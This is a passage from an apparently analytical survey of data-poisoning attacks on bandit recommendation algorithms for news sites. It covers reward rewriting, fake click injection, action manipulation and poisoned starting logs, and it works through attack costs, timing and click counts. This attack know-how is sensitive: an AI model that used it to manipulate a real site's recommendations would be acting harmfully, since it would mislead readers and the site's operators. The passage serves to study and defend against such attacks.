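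Liu and Shroff also studied sites that update in batches, for example overnight. An attacker who can edit the day's log before the update can find the smallest changes needed by solving a standard optimization problem. They simulated 1,000 batches, each with five arms and 1,000 rounds, with the worst arm as the target. Every attack made the algorithm pick that arm in the next round with a probability of at least about 95%. The changes amounted to less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for epsilon-greedy, less than 5% for Thompson sampling and less than 2% for UCB. Ma and colleagues had earlier applied the same approach to contextual bandits.

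*Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021) studies an attacker who cannot see which articles the algorithm picks. The attacker decides how to change every article's reward before the algorithm picks one. In the first phase, the attacker sets every reward to 0 whatever readers do, so the algorithm tries all the articles and records many failures for each. In the second phase, the attacker sets the target article's reward to 1 and all others to 0. The attacker then stops. The target's average reward falls towards its true value but stays above the other articles' averages, and the algorithm picks those articles too rarely for their averages to recover.

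Because this attacker can't tell which rewards the algorithm will see, Xu and colleagues measure the attack by the number of corrupted rounds instead of the total change in rewards. Against UCB and Thompson sampling, that number is of order K log T / μ², where μ is the target's true average reward. In a simulation of 50,000 rounds with arms that had rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, corrupting the first 100 rounds made both algorithms choose the worse arm almost every time afterwards.

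News articles have average click rates far below 0.8. For a target with a 2% click rate, 1/μ² is 1,600 times as large as at 0.8, and scaling up the simulated attack by that factor would take 160,000 corrupted rounds, more than three times the length of the run. The attack could still be practical on a large site. The attacker must control every click report for a while but doesn't need access to the log. A tampered reporting script could do this by always reporting a click on the target's headline and never on any other.

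### Algorithms built for hostile rewards

Algorithms that make no assumption about where rewards come from might do better. The best known, Exp3, randomizes its choices and keeps its regret over T rounds to about √T even if an adversary has chosen every reward in advance. The attack by Xu and colleagues doesn't work on Exp3.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) showed that Exp3 is still vulnerable to an attacker who changes only the rewards the algorithm sees. The attacker sets the reward of every other article to the minimum and leaves the target article's reward alone. Since the algorithm learns only the reward of the article it picked, its data are exactly what they would be if the other articles really were that bad. Its regret guarantee therefore still holds, with the target as the best article, so low regret forces the algorithm to pick the target.

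Ma and Zhou measured the attack's effect on Exp3 over a million rounds with two arms. When the target always earned 0.5 and its rival 1, Exp3 picked the target in 1.5% of rounds without the attack and 98.5% with it. The attacker's changes to the rewards totaled about 14,500. In a harder case the target always earned nothing, so the attacker also had to add small amounts to its rewards. Exp3 then picked the target in 92.4% of rounds, and the changes totaled about 114,000.

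They also attacked ExpRb, a variant that can withstand corruption up to a total limit its operator states in advance. In the harder case, ExpRb picked the target in 89.7% of rounds when its assumed limit was √T and in 50.7% when the limit was T^0.9. At the higher limit, the attack changed rewards by a total of about 515,000 points, or half a point per round.

Attacking Exp3 requires a larger total change to rewards. Ma and Zhou prove that an attacker who knows how fast a site's regret grows, but not which algorithm it uses, must in the worst case change rewards by a total at least proportional to that regret. For Exp3 this total is of order √T, compared with √(log T) for an attack designed for UCB.

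Low regret also offers no protection when the target is about as good as its rivals. Ma and Zhou give the example of a seller who wants the recommender to favour one of two equally popular products. The site loses no clicks by showing only that product, so an operator watching for lost clicks will see nothing wrong. Newspapers often have two stories of similar appeal, and the choice between them can matter politically.

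### Attacks on contextual bandits

Garcelon and colleagues extended the attack to contextual bandits such as LinUCB. Their attacker replaces every reward for a non-target article with random noise that averages zero and leaves the target's rewards unchanged. If every kind of reader has some chance of clicking on the target, the target becomes the best choice for all of them. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the attack succeeds against any algorithm whose regret is o(T).

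They tested it on simulated problems and on two public datasets, Jester (ratings of jokes) and MovieLens (ratings of films), with a million rounds each. The algorithms were LinUCB, linear Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and Exp4, a relative of Exp3 that chooses among the suggestions of several experts. On the simulated problems, every algorithm picked the target at least 97.8% of the time on average. On Jester and MovieLens the averages were above 94%, and the lowest single result was 77%, for Thompson sampling.

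Garcelon and colleagues also studied an attacker who falsifies the description of the reader and leaves the reward alone. When the algorithm is about to pick a rival to one of the targets, the attacker multiplies all the numbers that describe the reader by a constant. LinUCB then receives an ordinary reward for a reader who looks exceptionally promising, and lowers its estimate of the rival. On MovieLens, with 30% of the arms as targets, the attack raised how often LinUCB picked a target from 31% to 99.6%. For linear Thompson sampling on the simulated problems, the figure rose only from 27% to 31%.

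*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020), by Liu and Lai, studies an attacker who changes which article the site shows. When the algorithm picks a rival to the article the attacker is promoting, the attacker makes the site show a different article, and the algorithm credits the rival with that article's clicks. The attack succeeds against UCB with a number of altered choices of order log T, where T is the number of rounds. Every click in the log is genuine, so a filter for fake clicks misses the attack.

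### When shared weights stop the attacker

All of these attacks rely on lowering one article's estimate without raising another's. This is possible when the algorithm keeps a separate record for each article, as in UCB and the basic version of LinUCB. It isn't always possible when all articles share one set of weights, because a false reward for one article then changes the estimates of the others. In *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) worked out exactly when the attacker cannot succeed.

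In their example, each article has two numeric features, and its expected reward is the weighted sum of those features. The true weights are (1, 1). The attacker's target is the first article.

| Article | Description | True reward | Reward with false weights (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 3 | 0 |
| Third | (−1, 2) | 1 | 4 |

For the attack to succeed, the algorithm has to show the target in almost every round. It then collects too many genuine rewards for the target for an o(T) budget to disguise, so it correctly learns that the second weight is 1. The attacker can falsify only the first weight, to some value a. The algorithm then estimates the second article at a + 2 and the third at 2 − a. These add up to 4 whatever a is, so at least one is 2 or more, which is more than the target's value of 1.

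If the third article weren't in the pool, false weights of (−2, 1) would rank the target first. The attacker could instead promote the third article, for example with false weights of (−0.6, 0.2). Whether the attack can succeed therefore depends on both the articles in the pool and the one the attacker wants to promote.

The general test is whether any set of weights, within the model's limit on their size, keeps the target's expected reward at its true value and puts every other article's strictly below it. If such weights exist, the attacker can generate the rivals' rewards from them and fool any algorithm with o(T) regret. If none exist, some algorithms with o(T) regret, including ordinary LinUCB, can resist every o(T) attack. Wang and colleagues also describe an attack that first gathers data to check which case applies. In attackable cases it defeats both LinUCB and Robust Phase Elimination,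 an algorithm designed to tolerate corrupted rewards.

The theorem assumes that each article has a fixed description and that all readers are alike. News recommenders that share weights, such as MSN's or hybrid LinUCB, also use information about the reader, so the theorem doesn't show whether sharing weights makes them safe.

### Who could do this to a news site

According to Jun and colleagues, an attacker could alter rewards either when each one is joined to the choice that produced it or when the joined records are sent to the module that updates the model. In the Decision Service, both steps happen inside the operator's own systems. Garcelon and colleagues concede that altering data in transit may be hardly feasible in practice, because authentication and encryption generally protect these channels. That leaves insiders and intruders with insider access as the possible attackers.

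Malware on readers' devices can also rewrite rewards, but, as in the earlier example, it would have to infect half of all devices to halve A's click rate. The theorems show that an attacker who can change any reward needs only a little tampering, but that result doesn't apply to someone who controls a small share of the readers.

### What changes when a reward is only 0 or 1

Several of the attacks that change rewards the least are impossible with clicks. In Zuo's approach, the attacker lowers a rival item's recorded reward the first time the algorithm picks it. Over a million rounds with σ at ½, this takes a gap of 3 × ½ × √13.8, or about 5.6, so the log would have to show a reward below −5 for a reader who either clicked or didn't. Jun and colleagues acknowledged that bounded or discrete rewards would need a new analysis. However, Zuo cites a 2022 proof by Rangi and colleagues that algorithms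 with o(T) regret remain vulnerable even when all rewards must stay between 0 and 1.

When rewards are clicks, an attacker can lower A's recorded rate only to zero, by erasing every click it gets. The gap between A and B can then be no larger than B's own click rate. Suppose A and B are new, readers click on A 4% of the time and on B 2% of the time, and the attacker erases all of A's clicks from the start. The table shows roughly how many clicks the attacker has to erase under the two UCB bonuses from the earlier example.

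| Total impressions | Clicks erased, UCB1 | B's share of impressions | Clicks erased, tighter bonus | B's share of impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 360 | 74% | 18 | 98.7% |
| 1 million | 1,700 | 96% | 27 | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 2,700 | 99.3% | 32 | 99.99% |

The number of clicks the attacker must erase grows slowly with traffic, as the theory predicts, and depends much more on the size of the bonus. UCB1 explores so much that it keeps showing A for tens of thousands of impressions, and the attacker has to erase clicks throughout. With the tighter bonus, the recommender stops showing A after several hundred impressions without a click, so the attacker has very few clicks to erase. Raising B's click rate above 4% by adding false clicks to its genuine impressions would take about 20,000 clicks per million impressions.

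Under UCB1, A gets 43,000 impressions in a million, and a record of no clicks on any of them would look odd to anyone who checked. The attacker could leave a quarter of A's clicks in place, giving it a more plausible recorded rate of 1%, but this would double the number of erased clicks to about 3,400 per million impressions and reduce B's share from 96% to 89%. Under the tighter bonus, A would have only about 670 impressions if every click were erased, and their lack of clicks would be far less conspicuous among dozens of short-lived stories.

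Sites that measure reward by something other than clicks, such as minutes of reading or a sum of several signals, may accept a wider range of values. If a site doesn't check that values are plausible, a single absurd record can be enough to make the recommender rarely show a story.

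## Attacks that add fake clicks

An attacker who can't edit a site's log may still be able to add to it. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and Schneider, 2020) gives an earlier model of this from online shopping. In it, a platform learns how to rank products from its customers, but some of them are fake users working for a seller, and the platform can't tell which. Learning algorithms that are optimal without fake users may then settle on very poor rankings.

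*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) is the main work on these attacks against bandits. The attacker adds fake records in batches. Each record names an article and gives a reward within the valid range, which for clicks means 0 or 1. The algorithm treats the record as real, so it updates the article's average reward, adds one to its impression count and moves on to the next round.

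Zeng and colleagues measure the attack cost mainly by the number of fake records. They also add up how far each fake reward lies from the article's true average, which allows a comparison with reward rewriting. Success is defined as for reward rewriting, except that only genuine rounds count and both measures must stay o(T).

This attacker can't erase a click, but can add a record for any article at any time, even one the algorithm hasn't just shown. As the MSN example showed, outsiders can't add records this freely on a site that joins clicks to impressions.

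### Why a buried article stays buried

In the attack that Zeng and colleagues call suppression, the attacker adds fake non-clicks to every rival of the target until the algorithm rarely recommends them. The attacker doesn't promote the target itself. Zeng and colleagues analyse the attack for the version of UCB that Jun and colleagues attacked, and use the same margin of error, β(n), for an average of genuine feedback.

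Their suppression lemma applies once a rival's recorded average, m_rival, satisfies

m_rival ≤ m_target − 2β(n_target) − 3σδ₀

where n is an article's number of recorded impressions and δ₀ a margin that the attacker chooses. With probability at least 1 − δ, UCB then doesn't pick the rival again before round exp(n_rival × δ₀²). As in the proof for reward rewriting, the rival's average can't recover while nobody sees the article, so it stays at least 3σδ₀ below the lowest value the target's average can reach. The rival can return only when its bonus, 3σ√(ln t / n_rival), grows larger than 3σδ₀, which takes until ln t reaches n_rival × δ₀².

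To hide a rival for all T rounds, the attacker must therefore make sure it has at least ln T / δ₀² records. With δ₀ at 0.2 and a million rounds, this is 13.8 / 0.04, or 346 records. Doubling that to 692 would hide the rival for a trillion rounds.

A fake non-click lowers the rival article's average. It also shrinks the article's bonus, because the algorithm counts one more showing and treats its estimate as more certain.

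### One batch or many

In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker waits until UCB has picked a rival ln T / δ₀² times and then adds all the fake records at once. If ℓ is the right-hand side of the condition above and r_min is the lowest valid reward, the number of fakes is

n_rival × (m_rival − ℓ) / (ℓ − r_min)

For example, if the rival has 346 records with an average of 60%, and ℓ is 20%, the attacker adds 692 non-clicks (346 × 0.4 / 0.2) to lower the average to 20%. Zeng and colleagues prove that the total number of fake records is of order log T, the same order as the total change in reward rewriting.

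A site might notice several hundred bad ratings arriving together, so the analysis also covers an attacker who can add at most f fake records per article at a time and must pause between batches. The pause is short enough that the rival stays hidden until the next batch, and the total number of fakes is the same as before.

This schedule works only if the first batch keeps the rival hidden until the second, which is hard to achieve with small batches. For example, adding ten zeros to 346 genuine records lowers the average by less than 3%. In the simulations, the attacker holds back a batch unless the calculation shows it will work.

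Zeng and colleagues tested both versions on data from MovieLens. They drew ten films, turned the ratings into likes and dislikes, and simulated a viewer's response to each film from its average rating. The attacker targeted the least popular film, using a δ₀ of 0.2 and, in the periodic version, batches of ten. After a million rounds, averaged over 20 runs, UCB had picked the target 99.68% of the time under either version. The attacker waited 346 rounds for each of the nine rivals, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining 0.32%.

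With the same number of fakes added at random times, UCB picked the target in only 0.02% of rounds. A fake dislike that arrives after a film has several hundred thousand genuine ratings barely changes the film's average.

To get the timing right, the attacker must know how often the algorithm has picked each rival, the current averages of the rivals and the target, and the length of the run. An insider could read these off a dashboard, but an outsider with a hundred fake accounts would have to guess, and their results would probably fall between 0.02% and 99.68%.

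The same idea works against Thompson sampling. In a simulation with ten arms, the target got 99.99% of a million rounds after fewer than 18 fake records on average. However, the simulation used rewards that varied by only about 0.05 around averages between 0.45 and 0.9, rather than clicks, so a single zero stood out far more than one non-click does among headlines that most readers ignore.

The number of fake clicks needed to attack epsilon-greedy depends on how exploration changes over time. If the site keeps exploring at a fixed rate, buried articles keep collecting genuine clicks, and the attacker needs a number of fakes proportional to T to cancel them. Zeng and colleagues note the same effect when genuine feedback reaches a buried article by another route, such as the exposure minimums at the New York Times.

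They also list what their model leaves out. Their learner accepts every record without filtering or auditing. It doesn't use information about readers, so the results don't extend to contextual bandits such as LinUCB. The model also has no user identities, so a thousand fake clicks from one account count the same as a thousand from different people.

### The guarantee at a news site's click rates

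Film ratings are positive far more often than headlines are clicked. *Double Doubly Robust Thompson Sampling for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) reports tests on Yahoo's 2009 log in which articles picked at random drew clicks on 3.4% of impressions, and those picked by the best bandit on 4.5%. Click rates of 2% for article B and 4% for article A are therefore realistic, and the proof has problems at such rates.

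For their main theorem, Zeng and colleagues assume that the lowest valid reward is below the target's true average minus 3β(1) and 3σδ₀. Here β(1) is the margin of error for an average based on a single impression. With σ at ½, which is the safe choice for rewards of 0 or 1, ten articles and δ at 0.05,

β(1) = √(2 × 0.25 × ln(π² × 10 / 0.15)) = √(0.5 × 6.49) = 1.80

so 3β(1) is 5.4. The lowest reward is 0, and the target would need a click-through rate of more than 540%.

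Zeng and colleagues point out that a weaker condition will do. When the attacker adds the fakes, the target's recorded average minus 2β(n_target) must be above the lowest reward by some fixed amount, however small. For a target with a 2% click rate, β(n) must therefore be below 0.01:

√((0.5 / n) × ln(658 n²)) < 0.01, or n > 5,000 × ln(658 n²)

Because n appears on both sides, this has to be solved by trial and error. The two sides meet at about n = 152,000, so the target needs roughly 150,000 genuine impressions before the attacker can start. At a click rate of 4%, it needs about 34,000.

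Few articles get 150,000 impressions while the algorithm still prefers something else. In the Yahoo system that Agarwal and colleagues described, the site tried out articles on a random sample of visits, where each article got 300 to 400 impressions every five minutes, or 22,000 to 38,000 over a life of six to eight hours. Complex, with 35,000 events a day in total, would take more than four days to reach 150,000. But at MSN's settings, with 20 articles and 1,000 requests a second, an article that the model doesn't favour would reach 150,000 in about two and a half hours.

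Even then, the margin 3σδ₀ must be smaller than the target's click rate. With the δ₀ of 0.2 from the film experiment, the margin is 30 percentage points. To bring it below two points, the attacker must choose a δ₀ below 0.0133, and every rival then needs more than 77,000 records. Nine rivals would take about 700,000 of a million rounds before the attack was complete. The UCB proof therefore gives no guarantee over a million impressions for articles with a 2% click rate.

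The attack can still do harm. The proof has to allow for a great deal of bad luck, but an attacker may accept a method that usually works. A calculation with average click rates gives a better idea of the effort the attack takes.

### Boosting B or burying A

In the earlier example, A has 10,000 impressions and a 4% click rate, while B, the target, has 2,000 impressions and a 2% click rate. Either about 42 fake clicks on B or 10,000 fake non-clicks on A would make their rates equal. B is 40 clicks short of a 4% rate, and each fake click reduces that shortfall by 0.96 of a click, because the extra impression raises the number of clicks needed by 0.04. A has 200 more clicks than a 2% rate requires, and each fake non-click reduces that surplus by only 0.02 of a click.

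The attacker has to keep adding fake clicks after the site starts showing B, because real readers click on it 2% of the time. Each genuine impression puts B another 0.02 of a click behind, and one fake click makes up for 48 such impressions. The fake clicks must therefore equal about 2% of B's impressions, which is about as many clicks as B's real readers supply. The operator can try to detect this steady stream.

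A purely greedy rule never shows A again once it is buried, so the attacker needs no more fakes. Epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1 still gives A one page view in 20, and the attacker must add one fake non-click to cancel each of these, or five per 100 page views. Boosting B takes only two per 100, so against this rule it needs fewer fakes than burying A, both to start and to maintain.

UCB with the tighter bonus falls between these cases. The table shows roughly how many fake records the attacker needs to keep B in the slot for a given number of genuine impressions, assuming both articles draw clicks at exactly their true rates.

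| Genuine impressions of B | Fake clicks on B | Fake non-clicks on A |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 260 | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 2,700 | 12,000 |
| 1 million | 29,000 | 14,000 |

Boosting B takes fake clicks on closer to 3% of its impressions here, because A's bonus keeps growing while the site isn't showing A. Burying A takes many fake non-clicks at the start and almost none after that. With 15,000 of them, the site would not show A for about 28 million impressions, and with 20,000, for longer than any site will exist. This is the exponential effect in the suppression lemma. The two methods need the same number of fake interactions at a little under half a million impressions.

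Two proofs support the idea that boosting must be paid for continually. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, consider sellers or restaurants that can raise their own ratings, for example with discounts, but can't touch anyone else's. Each has a budget B for the total change to its rewards. If its true average is Δ below the best one, UCB picks it at most

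max(3B/Δ, 81σ² ln T / Δ²) + 3

times on average. A large budget therefore buys impressions only in proportion to its size. *Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations* (2021) contains the matching result in the other direction: to get many more than log T picks from UCB, a weaker arm needs a budget that grows at least in proportion to them.

Feng and colleagues conclude that standard bandit algorithms are already robust if the attacker can't alter the best arm's rewards. Jun and colleagues' attack, whose total change to the rewards grows only with log T, depends on altering the best arm's rewards. An attacker who injects fake clicks can do this too, because a fake non-click lowers the best arm's average without altering any genuine record.

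The bound is loose for news. With Δ = 0.02 and a million impressions, its second term alone is about 700,000, so the bound rules out very little until the attacker has changed rewards by more than 4,600 in total. The proportional relationship is more useful than the constant.

So far B has had only one rival. If ten stories in the pool are better than B, an attacker who targets the rivals has to push all ten below B, and the effort for each depends on how many impressions it has had. An attacker who boosts B with fake clicks only has to raise it above the strongest of the ten.

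Joining clicks to impressions also makes it easier to boost B than to demote A. An outsider can add a non-click to A only when the site shows them A, which happens less often as the attack succeeds. When a boost succeeds, the site shows B to more visitors, including the fake ones, which gives the attacker more chances to click it.

### What a short life changes

In the example, burying A takes less effort only if B then runs for nearly 50 times as many impressions as A had collected before the attack. Most news stories don't last long enough for that. If traffic is steady and B has eight hours left, burying A takes less effort only if A has held the slot for less than about ten minutes.

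Stories last longer on some sites, but not by enough to change the comparison for ordinary news. Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2020) found in *MIND* that more than 84.5% of articles in a 2019 Microsoft News log disappeared within two days of first appearing. In *Is This News Still Interesting to You?*, Ryu, Ko and Kim (2025) measured how long articles at the Norwegian newspaper Adresseavisen took to collect 90% of their clicks. Sports stories took about 10 hours on average and consumer stories more than two weeks. For a consumer story with two weeks to run, burying a rival could be worthwhile if the attacker acted within about seven hours of the rival's appearance.

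If a story is over by the next morning, suppressing it for one evening is as bad for its author as suppressing it permanently. The attacker therefore gains nothing from the years of suppression that the lemma guarantees, even though they require thousands of fake records at the start.

News sites may also restore a buried article faster than a textbook bandit would. In a random sample of visits, Yahoo kept showing articles that had lost the main slot, and its models gave recent clicks more weight than old ones. To hold A's estimated click rate at half its true value in that sample, an attacker would have to add a fake non-click for each genuine impression, or 300 to 400 every five minutes. Raising B's estimated rate from 2% to 4% would take about seven fake clicks in the same time.

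Those seven clicks could get B a trial in the main slot but not keep it there. Once Yahoo promoted an article, it scored the article with a separate model trained on visits where the article held that slot. At 1,000 such visits a second, fake clicks equal to 2% of B's impressions would come to 20 a second. A boost would therefore take few fake clicks on a small site, or while a large site is still trying an article out, and many at the top of a large site's home page.

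### Fake records in a starting log

A site that installs a bandit may start it with old click data so that it doesn't have to learn from scratch. In *Beyond Reward Suppression* (October 2026), Zeng, Poon and colleagues study an attacker who can add fake records to this data before the launch but can do nothing afterwards. They ask how the attacker should divide the fakes between the item being promoted and its rivals. Earlier attacks mostly tried to make the rivals look worse, whereas sellers who buy fake reviews on Amazon usually buy good ones for their own products.

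Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the target's true average is close to 0. After the launch, genuine non-clicks dilute the fake clicks. To hold the target's average at a height ρ until round T, the attacker needs about Tρ fake clicks. Each rival's UCB bonus also has to fit below ρ, which takes 9σ² ln T / ρ² records with a reward of 0. With K articles, the total is

Tρ + 9σ² (K − 1) ln T / ρ²

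If ρ rises by 1%, the first term grows by 1% and the second shrinks by about 2%. The total is smallest when the first term is twice the second, so two thirds of the fakes go to the target. Zeng and colleagues prove that, when the target's average is near the minimum reward, any attack on UCB that uses close to the fewest possible fakes must divide them this way. Their attack on Thompson sampling uses the same split, while their attack on epsilon-greedy sends half the fakes to the target and half to its rivals combined.

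The lowest total is approximately

3 × (9σ² (K − 1) T² ln T / 4)^(1/3)

With ten articles, σ = ½ and a million rounds, this comes to about 124,000 fake records. About 82,000 are clicks on the target, and each of the nine other articles gets about 4,600 non-clicks. The target's average then stays above roughly 8% until the end, although hardly any real readers click on it.

The formula grows more slowly than T, so the attack meets the formal definition of success, but the share of fake records falls only gradually, from 12% of a million rounds to about 1.4% of a billion. For 35,000 rounds, a day's events at Complex, the formula gives 12,000 fakes, a third of the records the algorithm would learn from.

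Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens with the film *Glitter* as the target. Only 11 of its 669 ratings were positive, a rate of 1.6%, which is close to the click rate of a weak headline. Each film started with five genuine ratings. In every run, UCB picked *Glitter* in every round after the launch. For comparison, they simulated an attacker who set the reward to 0 each time UCB picked a rival. That attacker had to alter far more records, and UCB still picked other films nearly half the time over a million rounds. Even a rival with no positive ratings is only 1.6 percentage points worse than *Glitter*, and UCB's wide bonus outweighs a gap that small for a long time.

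A news site offers less opportunity for this attack than a film service. A story published this morning has no records in last month's log, so nobody could have forged any for it. Yahoo gave new articles a starting estimate from an offline model of older articles' features, and forged records could distort that estimate. But neither paper by Zeng and colleagues covers attacks on models with shared features like this one. The attack suits guides, recipes and other pages that stay online for months.

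The forged log would also look strange, because five genuine ratings and 82,000 fake clicks would give the target a starting click-through rate of almost 100%. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their learner uses all its starting data without checking it, and they suggest filtering, auditing or giving less weight to old records for future work. They also assume that the log holds only a few genuine records per article. More genuine records would make each average harder to move, but they would also make the attack easier by shrinking the rivals' bonuses. The paper leaves open which effect is larger.

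## Attacks tested on logged click data

Almost all the figures so far come from proofs, simulations or film ratings. Ma and colleagues ran the main test on real news clicks, using a log from Yahoo's front page. Their attacker gets into the site's systems at night and changes some of the day's rewards before the model trains on them, so that the next day the model shows a chosen article to a chosen kind of reader, such as people with certain political views.

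### The smallest change that works

The attacker knows the learning algorithm and can read the whole log. For each past impression i, they choose an amount Δᵢ to add to the reward. The aim is to

minimize the sum of all Δᵢ²

while making sure that, for the chosen reader and every rival article,

target's score ≥ rival's score + ε

where ε is a small safety margin, 0.001 in the experiments. The scores are like LinUCB's: a predicted click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty.

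The bonus depends on which readers have seen an article, not on whether they clicked, so changing rewards has no effect on it. The prediction responds in simple proportion. Adding Δᵢ to the reward from a past reader with description xᵢ changes the article's predicted click rate for the chosen reader x* by

(x*ᵀ V⁻¹ xᵢ) × Δᵢ

The number in brackets is largest for past readers who resemble the chosen reader, so the attacker changes their rewards most. The scores change in proportion to the changes in rewards, so standard software can find the exact solution.

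That solution is rarely a valid click log. Suppose the model has no information about readers and the target has 400 impressions. The number in brackets is then 1/401 for every reader, and the smallest change that raises the target's score by 10 percentage points adds about 0.1 to each of the 400 rewards. A click log can't store a tenth of a click, but about 40 whole clicks would have the same effect.

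Ma and colleagues first solve for altered rewards that can take any value between 0 and 1, then round those above a threshold to clicks and the rest to non-clicks. They try 10,000 thresholds, discard those whose rounded rewards no longer make the model pick the target, and keep the one that flips the fewest rewards. Past readers with identical descriptions and responses get the same fractional change, so a threshold flips all of their rewards or none. An attacker who chose rewards one by one might need fewer flips than Ma and colleagues report.

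### The test on Yahoo's log

The log covers the first ten days of May 2009 and holds about 46 million visits. The attack needs a fixed set of articles, so Ma and colleagues used the period from 7:25 to 10:35 on 1 May, when the pool contained the same 20 articles. They trained the model on the first 8,000 visits, less than ten minutes of traffic, and kept the rest for testing. They report 243,667 visits for the whole period and 163,667 for testing, but subtracting the 8,000 training visits should leave 235,667.

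The model was OFUL, a relative of LinUCB that calculates the size of its bonus from the data. Each reader is described by the same six numbers Li and colleagues used for LinUCB, and many people can share one description. Ma and colleagues attacked the most common description in the test data, one of medium frequency and the rarest. Each attack targeted the article with the lowest score for readers with that description, and all three succeeded.

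| Chosen reader | Test visits by such readers | Rewards flipped | Share of training rewards | Test visits where the model's pick changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 5,508 | 82 | 1.0% | 53.9% |
| Middling | 106 | 9 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Rarest | 1 | 19 | 0.2% | 50.4% |

Every flip turned a non-click on the target article into a click, and the rivals' rewards did not change. In a simulation in the same paper, where rewards could take any value, the attacker raised the target's score from 0.097 to 0.605 and also lowered the scores of the two strongest rivals to 0.604. With clicks, an attacker can lower a rival's score only by erasing one of its few clicks. If the exact solution reduces such a click from 1 to 0.9, rounding returns it to 1.

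Ma and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs little effort, since the flips make up 1% of the training rewards or less. But the flips all fall on one article. With 8,000 visits and 20 articles, each article had about 400 impressions, so 82 flips changed roughly one in five of the target's rewards. The paper also gives the size of the changes relative to the original rewards, which implies about 251 genuine clicks in the training data, or 3.1% of visits. An average article would have had about 12 of them. Adding 82 would raise its recorded click rate to nearly 24% and the total number of clicks in the log by a third.

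The attacks also changed what many other readers would see. The most common kind of reader made only 3% of the test visits, but the attack on them changed the model's pick on 54% of visits. It altered only the target article's rewards, so every changed pick was a switch to or from that article. The attack on the rarest kind of reader promoted the same article with 19 flips and affected almost as many visits as the 82 flips for the most common kind. An attacker who wants a large audience might therefore do better to aim at an unusual reader.

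Ma and colleagues point out that an operator could use these side effects to detect an attack. These effects may be weaker on sites that know more about their readers. In simulations with five articles, the median share of readers affected fell from 43.5% to 3.5% as the number of features grew.

### Which readers an attacker can reach

Ma and colleagues also proved exactly when the attack is impossible. A reader is out of reach only if, for at least one rival article, both of these conditions hold:

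1. The reader's description has nothing in common with that of anyone who has seen the target or the rival. In algebraic terms, xᵀxᵢ = 0 for every such past reader i.
2. The target's bonus for this reader is smaller than the rival's bonus plus ε.

The model predicts a reader's clicks from the clicks of past readers who share features with them. Under the first condition, no past readers do, so the predicted click rate is zero for both articles, whatever rewards the attacker writes into the log. The choice between them then depends only on the bonuses, which the attacker can't change.

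As more people see the articles and the log grows, fewer readers meet the first condition, so the attacker can reach more of them. In an example with three features and one past reader per article, the readers one rival protected filled a disc. Adding a second past reader to that rival's record reduced the disc to a line.

On Yahoo's front page, the theorem doesn't guarantee protection for any reader once the site has shown every article. One of the six numbers describing each reader is always 1, and the other five, which Li and colleagues built as degrees of membership in five groups, are never negative. The dot product of any two readers' numbers is therefore always positive.

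The theorem shows only that an attack is possible, and it lets rewards take any value. An attack also needs more flips when there is more data, because each flip changes the click rate less. If Ma and colleagues had trained on the full three hours, each article would have had about 12,000 impressions instead of 400. Raising the target's recorded click rate by the same amount would then have taken about 30 times as many flips, although the gap between the scores might also have been smaller.

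### After the update

Ma and colleagues trained the model once on the altered log and then checked which article it would pick for each test visit. The model didn't learn from those visitors' clicks, so the experiment can't show how long the attack would last.

How long forged clicks keep promoting the target depends on how often the site updates its model. If it trains overnight, the model's picks stay in place all day. On a site that learns within minutes, impressions from genuine readers would quickly lower the target's inflated click rate. If those readers click on the target 3.1% of the time, its recorded rate falls from 24% to 6% after about 2,400 impressions. With the target on half of all pages, the traffic in this log would supply those impressions in about four minutes. The target's bonus would shrink at the same time.

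Replay evaluation could have tested this on the same log. It keeps only the visits where the algorithm's pick matches the article Yahoo showed. Yahoo chose among K articles at random, so the picks match with probability 1/K regardless of the reader or what the algorithm has learned. The kept visits are therefore a fair sample.

Li and colleagues proved this for any algorithm whose picks depend only on the current reader and the visits kept so far. This includes a learner under attack, as long as the attacker's changes depend only on the same information. A researcher could therefore run an attack through the log in order, altering the rewards the learner receives and counting the genuine clicks separately. None of the attack studies described so far did this.

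With 20 articles, the method skips 19 of every 20 visits, so the 235,667 visits left after training would yield about 11,800. That is still several times the 2,400 impressions in the estimate above.

A single replay of an attack could also mislead. Li and colleagues proved that the error shrinks as the log grows if the rule for choosing articles is fixed, but that this isn't true of all learning algorithms. In their counterexample, an algorithm chooses article 1 or article 2 based on the first reader, then shows that article forever. If everyone clicks on article 1 and nobody clicks on article 2, each run gives a click rate of 100% or 0%, although the average across runs is 50%. A learner under attack can behave similarly, because a few early clicks may decide whether it ever shows an article again.

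Li and colleagues recommend averaging over many runs. They ran three algorithms 100 times, each time on a random half of about 4 million visits. The click rates varied by 2.4% of their mean for epsilon-greedy and by less than 1.5% for UCB and LinUCB. These runs included no forged clicks, and the spread under attack could be much wider.

### What a stored log leaves out

A log of random picks doesn't show how readers respond when one article stays at the top for hours. Li and colleagues noted that someone who keeps seeing the same article may become less likely to click on it. To compare logged and live results, they had to count a reader's consecutive views of one article as a single visit. This fatigue would probably help a recommender recover from an attack that promotes an article, since genuine readers would click on it less over time.

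The log also can't show whether Yahoo's filters would have caught the forged clicks. It describes each reader by six numbers, so 82 clicks from one browser look the same as 82 clicks from different people. The experiment therefore can't help estimate the chances of an outsider, whose clicks would have to pass the filters. An insider could avoid this by editing the log afterwards.

Yahoo's editors refreshed the article pool every hour, but Ma and colleagues ran their experiment on a period with no changes. On a live site, a new article with a large bonus could replace the target article soon after the attack. Li and colleagues' proof also assumes a fixed pool, although their estimates remained stable when they replayed logs with changing pools.

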